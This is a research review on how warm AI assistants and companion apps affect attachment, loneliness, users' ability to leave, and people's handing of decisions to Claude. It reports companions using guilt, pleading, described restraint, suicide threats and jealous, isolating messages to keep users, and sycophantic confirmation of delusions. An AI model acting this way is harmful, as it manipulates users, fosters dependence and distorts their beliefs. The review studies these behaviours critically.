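Kirk and colleagues also gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 10 for how relationship-seeking they were. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's model with λ at 0.28. That is more than halfway from the unsteered model to the level at which attachment peaked.

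Models would have become warmer whether companies trained them on people's approval after single chats or deliberately made them friendlier, so we can't infer the cause from the trend. Companies that only want people to enjoy their products have a reason to stop at moderate warmth, because people dislike more than that, but unfortunately moderate warmth also makes people most attached.

Making a model warmer may also make it more sycophantic. On a standard test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trials used a narrower range of λ. Some of the attachment the researchers attribute to warmth may therefore be a response to the model's agreement. A company that wants a friendly assistant that still disagrees with people would have to counteract this tendency.

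### Other trials and longer use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and some talked to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Over the month, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

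In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after accounting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. This result best supports the worry about heavy use, but the researchers didn't assign people to use ChatGPT more or less. Someone who goes through a breakup in the second week, for example, may both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier because of the breakup.

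The results for the features that the researchers assigned are more reassuring. People used the engaging voice the longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who typed. The voices' advantages over text faded with heavier use, and comparing people with equal use is imperfect when the voice itself affects how long they talk. But the more engaging design clearly raised use without clearly raising dependence, which is evidence against assuming that the two rise together. Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

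*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, but it suggests that a daily chat isn't especially addictive for ordinary people.

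Some experiments have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several, including one by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. These findings needn't conflict with Kirk and colleagues' results, because a chat can comfort someone for an evening without making her less lonely a month later.

The Kirk and MIT trials mostly recruited people who hadn't been looking for a companion, whereas Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, when roughly a quarter had stopped using chatbots. People who had used Character.AI most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. They also tended to confide in it more a year later and use it more for companionship. But people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than anyone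 else. Attachment may therefore grow out of habitual use in people who weren't looking for a friend. If so, makers of general assistants can't dismiss it as a problem only for companion apps.

The year-long study lost 63% of its participants, largely because many had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey, so the study may have missed some of the most attached people.

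People may also carry attachment from one system to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. They had spent very little time with the new chatbot, and nobody had designed it to charm them. This suggests that part of what looks like a product's effect comes from its users' expectations.

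### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most people do. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone does four things:

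- wants to stay close to them
- turns to them for comfort when distressed
- uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world
- feels distress at being apart from them

A small child typically does all four with a parent. Addiction also has strict criteria. Addicts lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or carry on despite real harm. Using a chatbot often or for comfort isn't enough to count as addiction.

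Impram and Szabo examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies had shown neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. By the same standard, Kirk and colleagues' trial showed neither. Sadness at the end of the week's chats is a mild form of distress at being apart, and wishing to discuss problems between sessions is something like turning to the AI for comfort. But nothing in the trial showed that people used the AI as a secure base or had lost control of anything.

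The review also has weaknesses. The psychologists had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct their set of studies, which they don't claim is complete. They covered research only up to 2025. Some people could be addicted even though the twelve studies fail to show it, particularly if few of the researchers looked for people who had tried to stop and couldn't.

A summary of research from Harvard describes these bonds in much stronger terms, calling AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, personal and affirming, with little risk of rejection. It mentions a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. However, people who feel close to a companion are presumably the ones who keep using it, and closeness is only part of attachment in the strict sense.

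*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of addiction: escapist roleplay, companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", which presumably means being unable to stop asking questions. Only the companionship type clearly depends on an emotional bond.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, also found signs of problems where attachment seemed weaker. They collected 248,830 Reddit posts from communities about AI companions and looked for signs of addiction in the interactions people described. Strong attachment appeared in 15% of the accounts of romantic partners, but disruption to people's lives was more common in accounts of AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The researchers inferred this from what people chose to post, so the percentages don't measure how common these problems are among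 users. They do suggest that an assistant can disrupt someone's life without being a romantic partner.

Users' reactions to loss are also hard to interpret. When Replika's maker removed the app's erotic roleplay, some users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, while allowing that they may not amount to a diagnosable addiction. But people also grieve when a friend moves abroad, so grief alone does not establish withdrawal.

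The question about autonomy doesn't depend on a diagnosis, since the nurse can be dependent on her assistant even if no psychiatrist would call her addicted. The evidence so far suggests that weeks of contact with a warm AI make many people somewhat fond of it, and that a minority may become more strongly attached. Whether they then find it hard to leave depends partly on the product, such as whether it sends messages that discourage them from leaving.

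### Whether AI takes the place of other people

On causal relational accounts, other people help a person stay autonomous, so even mild fondness for an assistant could weaken autonomy if it leads people to spend less time with each other. If a friend asks a nurse whether she wants to leave nursing or is only tired, the nurse gets some practice at working out what she wants. She could lose this practice if she spends that time with an assistant instead, even if the assistant is pleasant and its advice is sound.

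Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best experiment on this question in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants, half of them for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups.

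The effect on loneliness was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move someone from the middle of the group to a point where about 54% of people were lonelier than she was. People also knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better without it. Everyone in the experiment had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found it hardest.

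About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who gave it up said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead. So AI may displace human contact by being useful, even if no one becomes attached to it. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer also became less lonely when they stopped using it, but the amount of time they normally spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years.

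Attachment to an AI system can grow without engagement optimisation. A man may ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning his mother because the answer is quick and good, even if the assistant doesn't flatter him.

Flattery from an assistant may affect how much people enjoy each other's company. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people they knew, and this seemed to account for part of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

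Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt increasingly understood by their assistants, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. Perhaps this is because Ibrahim and colleagues had everyone discuss personal matters, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated politics. Whatever the reason, the difference casts some doubt on Kirk and colleagues' conclusion that these relationships create a desire for company without the understanding that normally goes with it. An assistant that does make people feel understood may compete more effectively with their friends.

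Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But they measured in-person contact only once, in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the companion reduced that contact or heavier users already had less of it.

Less contact with other people doesn't always mean less autonomy. The excitable woman in Benson's example, whose physician husband taught her to distrust her own mind, might recover some self-trust if she talked to him less and to an assistant more. A lonely man who practises difficult conversations with an AI companion may end up seeing more of his friends. On a causal account, the effect on autonomy depends on whether the people someone loses touch with were helping her to think for herself, which a count of her social contacts doesn't measure.

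Zhao and colleagues asked people directly about their sense of autonomy. The groups didn't differ when the two weeks without AI ended. Two weeks later, after people were free to use AI again, those who had gone without it for longer reported feeling more autonomous and more competent, by about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that such effects may take time to appear. But only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey, and by the end of the main experiment 26% of the one-day group had already dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The result for autonomy was also of borderline statistical significance. And people who have just managed two weeks without ChatGPT may feel more capable out of pride, whether or not they have become better at deciding things for themselves.

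## What makes an AI companion hard to leave

The nurse can be fond of an assistant without losing any autonomy, as long as she can act on a decision to stop using it, whether for the evening or for good. Researchers have run experiments on how people end a chat, but most of what they know about giving up a companion comes from interviews and online posts.

Friendships often fade without anyone ending them, because people move away or change jobs. A companion app stays on the phone, so the user has to choose to end the relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this lack of natural endpoints among the features that could reduce autonomy, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

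### Messages that answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to an AI companion before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. An app could respond to a farewell by trying to keep the person talking.

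To find out whether apps do this, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps and, after four exchanges, send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, or sounded hurt. Others demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding her back.

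In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of these tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative, so a company can evidently make a companion that doesn't use these tactics.

Real users may receive these messages more or less often than GPT-4o did. About a third of the replies the coders counted as manipulative were mild ones like "You're leaving already?", which people also say out of politeness. The 13% that described restraining the user are harder to excuse.

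The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

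| Reply to the farewell | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading and sounding hurt | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, but the comparison overstates their effect. A neutral goodbye closes a conversation, while the other replies invite an answer, so an ordinary question about someone's plans for the evening might also have kept people talking. The researchers had also told people to say goodbye, so many participants may not have particularly wanted to leave. Much of the extra conversation was people repeating that they were going, which happened in three quarters of the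 250 chats the researchers read in which people had sent at least one more message. About 43% were polite about it, including some whose chatbot had just pretended to grab them.

In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of something more to say raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Expected enjoyment stayed at about 57, so the prospect of enjoyment wasn't what made people stay. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require a strong bond. Guilt didn't help to explain people's behaviour. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after the other replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they told Jessie off and then left.

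Staying without enjoyment is a little like a gambler's wanting without liking, though television cliffhangers also make people curious and an extra minute and a half is a small loss. More worryingly, the hint kept people longest without making them want to abandon the app, while pleading put them off. A company that chose farewells by how long users stayed and how many remained customers would therefore end up with hints, which users are less likely to resent.

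The apps don't seem to have reached that point. Hints made up only about 16% of their manipulative replies, compared with 21% for hurt pleas. This is weak evidence that nobody had carefully tuned the farewells, and that the models were imitating clingy characters from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from training, developers' instructions or neither.

### The urge to look after a companion

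People usually turn to AI companions for comfort, but unlike a favourite coat, a companion can also send messages that sound hurt and ask for comfort. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas argues that such messages trigger people's urge to look after someone who seems upset. A user who leaves a needy companion loses a source of comfort and also feels that she is abandoning someone, which De Freitas calls a "double whammy". He thinks adolescents may be especially vulnerable to it, as may older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to care for.

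The farewell experiments offer this idea little support. The reply that began "I exist solely for you, remember?" kept people chatting for less time than any other manipulative reply. But participants had used Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and few people feel responsible for a companion that quickly. De Freitas predicts that needy messages will be more effective at keeping people who are already attached to a companion. He also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will draw people away from others, beyond any effect of going to it for comfort. Researchers could test the first prediction by having some people use a companion for a month before it sends them a needy message.

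Accounts from long-term users fit the idea better. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system as young adults. Most of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. When a young man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, which moved the conversation away from his tiredness.

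People can feel guilty about hurting a companion even when they know it is artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Many people also cry at films they know are fictional, but a companion, unlike a film, can respond to what the teenager does next and reward them for staying at home.

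### What users say about leaving

In two of Chen and Hiniker's cases, a companion resisted a user's attempt to leave for good, though both relationships ended. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, and its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another wanted to leave a possessive Character.AI character, which responded by threatening suicide. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

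In the clearest case of someone failing to leave, a man wanted to give up Kindroid but kept going back because his companions' faces and gestures seemed so lifelike. The companions hadn't pleaded with him to stay. His case suggests that an appealing product can be harder to leave than a manipulative one, though a single case is very weak evidence.

Some companions also commented on the other people in a user's life. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and that he would always be on her side. Another woman's companion reacted so jealously to her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, the companion sent notifications asking why she wasn't with it instead.

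Messages like these could isolate someone who came to believe them. Chen and Hiniker think the messages may stop people from looking for support elsewhere, but the interviews don't establish that they did. A friend might well say the same about the concert, and might be right. The companion whose farewell made its user hesitate had earlier agreed that she should go out and talk to people, but added that she always had it until then.

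In one account, a woman's AI companion would quarrel with her and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win him back, and then had to pay to continue.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote and how people felt about it, but not why the software produced it. For example, another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The company may have been careless about how such a character would behave without intending that behaviour.

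In another article on the same 16 people, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker report that participants compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and had become less interested in dating people. They also said the relationship had improved their well-being, taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. Relationships tended to end when the companion lost its continuity or no longer seemed enough, and people often came back afterwards.

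We can't tell from these interviews how often people struggle to leave. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and by writing to people who had posted about their relationships. Someone who tried a companion for a week and forgot about it would be unlikely to take part.

The study of teenagers' posts is much larger but has a similar problem. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, then told a model to favour passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. They also had to infer the writers' ages from the text. The posts therefore illustrate dependence but don't show how common it is. One person described using a chatbot almost every day and neglecting sleep, schoolwork and friends. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and a third kept renewing a subscription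 because losing access felt unbearable. If these accounts are accurate, all three writers depended on their companions in the full sense, and none mentioned a companion begging them to stay.

### When the company changes the companion

A companion can also disappear or change while its user wants to stay. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, catalogued 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which companies disrupted people's relationships with companions:

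| What the company did | Occasions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate closed its whole service |
| Cut how much people could chat, or how much history they could see | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of some users' chats |
| Narrowed what people could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic content for teenagers |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | Character.AI's new model made characters repetitive, according to users |
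| Removed one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app left the App Store |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic roleplay |

Companies gave safety or legal compliance as a reason in half of these cases. Eleven had commercial or organisational causes. In one of them, the maker of Moxie, a companion robot, ran out of funding.

Do and colleagues then examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of these events, using unrelated forums to account for wider changes in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these rises were larger when the change removed something central to the relationship, or when the company did little to help people through it. But apart from complete shutdowns and losses of access, the researchers included only changes that had already provoked a documented backlash,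 so their results don't describe updates in general, most of which presumably cause little grief.

Two of the best-known cases were Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023 and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a comparison of 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, 20% about Replika and 15% about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". People who post on Reddit probably use the apps more than most users do, and the researchers didn't assess anybody clinically.

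The way users expect to react to losing an AI companion sounds more like grief than annoyance at a worse product. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked active Replika users to imagine various losses. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but De Freitas adds in his later article that they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet.

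Grief after an update gives some idea of how distressing it would be for an attached user to leave, since she would lose the same companion. It probably overstates the distress, because a person who chooses to leave can prepare. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those who weren't, especially if they were strongly attached. Companies seldom help users prepare. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users get no closure when a platform ends these relationships.

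Some users try to take control when their companion changes. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Most interviewees used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and none had set out to find a partner. They kept documents recording their companion's personality and their history together, and repeated particular phrases after an update to bring back its old manner. One woman wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering safety restrictions. Many moved their companion to Claude, Grok or Gemini by copying its instructions and records, though some doubted that the result was the same companion.

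Some companions encouraged these moves, and a few expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. These appeals to users' care worked against the company by giving users a reason to take their business elsewhere, so needy messages can't all come from a plan to retain customers. They may be what a model tends to write when it plays a partner in danger.

Changing a companion is a poor way to keep people. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) described abandoning companions whose personalities had shifted, and one had given up on AI relationships. But some of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed preferred the newer GPT-5 because it flattered them less.

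A company can still profit from attachment when it controls access. After the protests in August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then retired it for good in February 2026. Someone who used GPT-4o only for spreadsheets could switch to its successor for free, while someone in love with it had to pay to keep it and lost it six months later anyway. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for this, such as the cost of running old models, but the arrangement hurt attached users most.

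### Which tactics are coercive, manipulative or dominating

The tests set out earlier give different answers for different tactics.

| Tactic | Coercion | Manipulation | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting at something more to say | No | Yes, if the hint is only bait | No |
| Pleading or sounding hurt | No | Yes | No |
| Describing physical restraint | No, since the user can close the app | Sometimes, though many users see through it | No |
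| Threatening suicide | At most an attempt | Yes | No |
| Saying that family won't understand | No | Yes, if there is no basis for it | Could contribute, by weakening ties that would help her leave |
| Quarrelling until free messages run out | No | Yes, and exploitative if the company profits from her wish to make up | Could contribute |
| Changing, retiring or repricing a companion | No | No | Yes, for users who can't replace it without severe loss |

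On Klenk's indifference view, a hint such as "before you go" is manipulative when a system produces it because it keeps people talking, whether or not anything worth hearing follows. The words alone don't make it manipulative, since a friend with real news might say the same thing. Pleading is easier to judge, because users have no reason to feel guilty about logging off unless the companion suffers when they do.

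A character's threat to kill itself if the user leaves comes closest to coercion. It resembles a man's threat to stop taking his medication if his girlfriend goes away. But giving in isn't the reasonable choice here, because no one would die if the user closed the app. A confused or very young user might not realise that, and a company that knowingly let its characters threaten such users could be responsible for coercion.

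Only the company's control over the companion amounts to domination, even when the company acts well. Many of the changes that Do and colleagues catalogued were meant to protect people, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the model it replaced. The affected users could only protest these decisions afterwards. Outside checks don't necessarily protect the relationship. Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and the change also applied to adults in other countries.

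How far a company dominates a user depends on what she could do about a change she hated. The nurse could take her questions to another assistant tomorrow and lose very little. Lee and colleagues' participants could move a companion to another service, but this would take some work and leave some doubt about whether it was still the same companion. Being free to switch gave little protection to one teenager in the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, who thought that a character rebuilt on another service would never feel like the companion they had known.

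## Handing over judgements and decisions

The nurse could give up her assistant tomorrow, but if she keeps it, she may hand over more and more of her thinking to it. Suppose she and her boyfriend keep quarrelling. In March she describes a row and asks for the assistant's opinion on what he might have meant, as she might ask a friend. In May she asks whether he is manipulative, and in July whether she ought to forgive him. In September she asks what to say to him and sends the assistant's draft word for word. By then she is relying on the assistant to decide what is true about him, what she owes him and what to do.

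None of these questions amounts to deference on its own. When she asks "Is he manipulative?", she is asking for a second opinion if she weighs the answer against what she knows of him and remembers that the assistant has heard only her side, but for a verdict if she simply accepts the answer. She may type the same words either way, so a transcript often won't show which she meant.

### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

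*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large attempt to measure how often this happens. It sampled 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead him into thinking the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure him into ranking economic needs above the environment when he cares more about the latter. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates his view, which he submits because he is short of time.

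A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these results. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what he understands about his illness, so she could disempower him, but she doesn't if she acts in what he considers his best interest.

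They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to it |
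| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The scale for beliefs mostly measures the assistant's conduct, while the scales for values and actions mostly measure the user's. A conversation could therefore be rated severe for action distortion even if all the advice in it was excellent.

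### How far to trust the ratings

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. It passed 110,233 conversations to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which rated them. The researchers then had models group similar conversations and summarise each group.

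To check the ratings, one person and Opus 4.5 each rated the same 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

Severe cases are so rare that even the low error rate these figures suggest matters. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the study, reasonably suspected that misreadings alone could produce rates as low as those it reported. Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion, or roughly 1% of those it read. If it wrongly rated 1% of conversations as severe, mistakes could account for nearly all of them. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out such an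 error rate, and the 96% figure counts a rating as correct even if the model called a moderate case severe.

It seems unlikely that all the severe cases are mistakes, because the summaries describe Claude telling people "CONFIRMED" when they claimed that intelligence services were stalking them. But the percentages are best read as rough guides to scale, and Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating them as precise.

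### How often people hand things over

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for action distortion as one in 6,000, and the rate for value judgements fell between the two. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

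Handing over decisions looks more common when moderate cases are included. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, compared with 7,883 for value judgements and 7,200 for beliefs.

Averages over all conversations also obscure higher rates on the topics that matter most to the direction of someone's life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

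Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, being attached to it, being unable to function well without it, and being in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Higher levels of each factor mostly went with more disempowerment potential and with more signs that someone had acted on it. This fits the idea that attachment and dependence lead people to delegate. But the same model rated the factors and disempowerment from the same text, and a crisis may lead someone both to become attached to Claude and to ask it what to do.

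The most dependent users asked about small decisions as well as big ones, with some asking whether to shower or eat first. Of the users in 3,850 conversations showing moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter seemed to have lost or rejected all other support. A smaller share had plenty of support, so isolation can't fully explain the dependence.

### Scripted messages and regret

When people handed over actions, they most often had Claude write something they could use unchanged, and most often for a personal relationship. In one group of conversations, users asked for message after message to send to someone they were attracted to, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction. Like the man who let an assistant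 draft his messages for a year, these users handed over the writing, but they also had Claude plan the courtship.

The researchers looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as regret. They found actualised action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

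People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is a rejection. "It wasn't me" is better evidence than regret about the outcome, because people who say it are complaining that the message didn't represent them. But someone whose partner has just blocked him has a motive to disown what he sent.

Actualised reality distortion was more common, at 0.048%. Users came to believe in conspiracies, for example, and most continued to believe in them. Users seem to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs.

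The researchers found no actualised case for value judgements, meaning they observed no case of Claude replacing someone's values with other ones. They point out that this doesn't prove there were none, because they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. People can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. The figures for beliefs and actions are probably too low for a similar reason, since few people return to a chat to report that its advice turned out badly.

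### Deference without disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues argue that deference disempowers people only if it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions against their own values. They do not consider it disempowering in itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority over them. They add that deference can create a potential for harm, especially without informed consent or safeguards.

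This definition seems right about a patient who trusts a good doctor. But it makes disempowerment depend on what happens to a person, not on what she can still do. If Claude tells the nurse to leave her boyfriend, she obeys without thinking, and leaving him happens to fit her values, then by this definition she isn't disempowered. On Meyers's account she may have lost something, if she no longer works such questions out for herself. The definition also makes a man who believes a false statistic slightly disempowered, though he may be directing his own life as much as ever. The study's percentages therefore can't be read as rates of lost autonomy, even if every rating is correct.

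The researchers also saw only one conversation at a time. If the nurse opens a new chat for every question, each chat could look mild even if together they cover her whole life. Someone else may appear to hand a decision over to Claude when they have already discussed it with three friends and may go on to ignore Claude's answer.

Users mostly asked for the direction Claude gave them. In conversations about value judgements, they nearly always requested the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed it. In conversations about beliefs, they tended to build on each confirmation, making the story more elaborate. This is evidence against Claude taking over uninvited, but users could still have been dependent on it, since a dependent person would ask too. We can't tell whether Claude's design encouraged them to ask, because the study didn't compare Claude with a differently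 designed assistant or with how people consult their friends.

All the conversations also came from one company's assistant. Other assistants and companion apps behave differently and attract different people, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actualised disempowerment increased in the summer and fell towards the end of the year.

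Growing dependence could explain this rise, but so could other changes. People brought more personal topics to Claude over the year, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump, and the increase took several months. Users may also have become more comfortable talking about their troubles.

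The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people rate a conversation in January. Thirty of them have handed over an important decision, and 400 are complaining about broken code. If better models reduce the complaints to 100 by December and nothing else changes, the same 30 people go from 3% of the ratings to 4.3%. Sharma and colleagues suspect that several causes contributed to the rise.

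### Whether approval encourages it

For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. People apparently gave Claude lower ratings only when they noticed that something had gone wrong.

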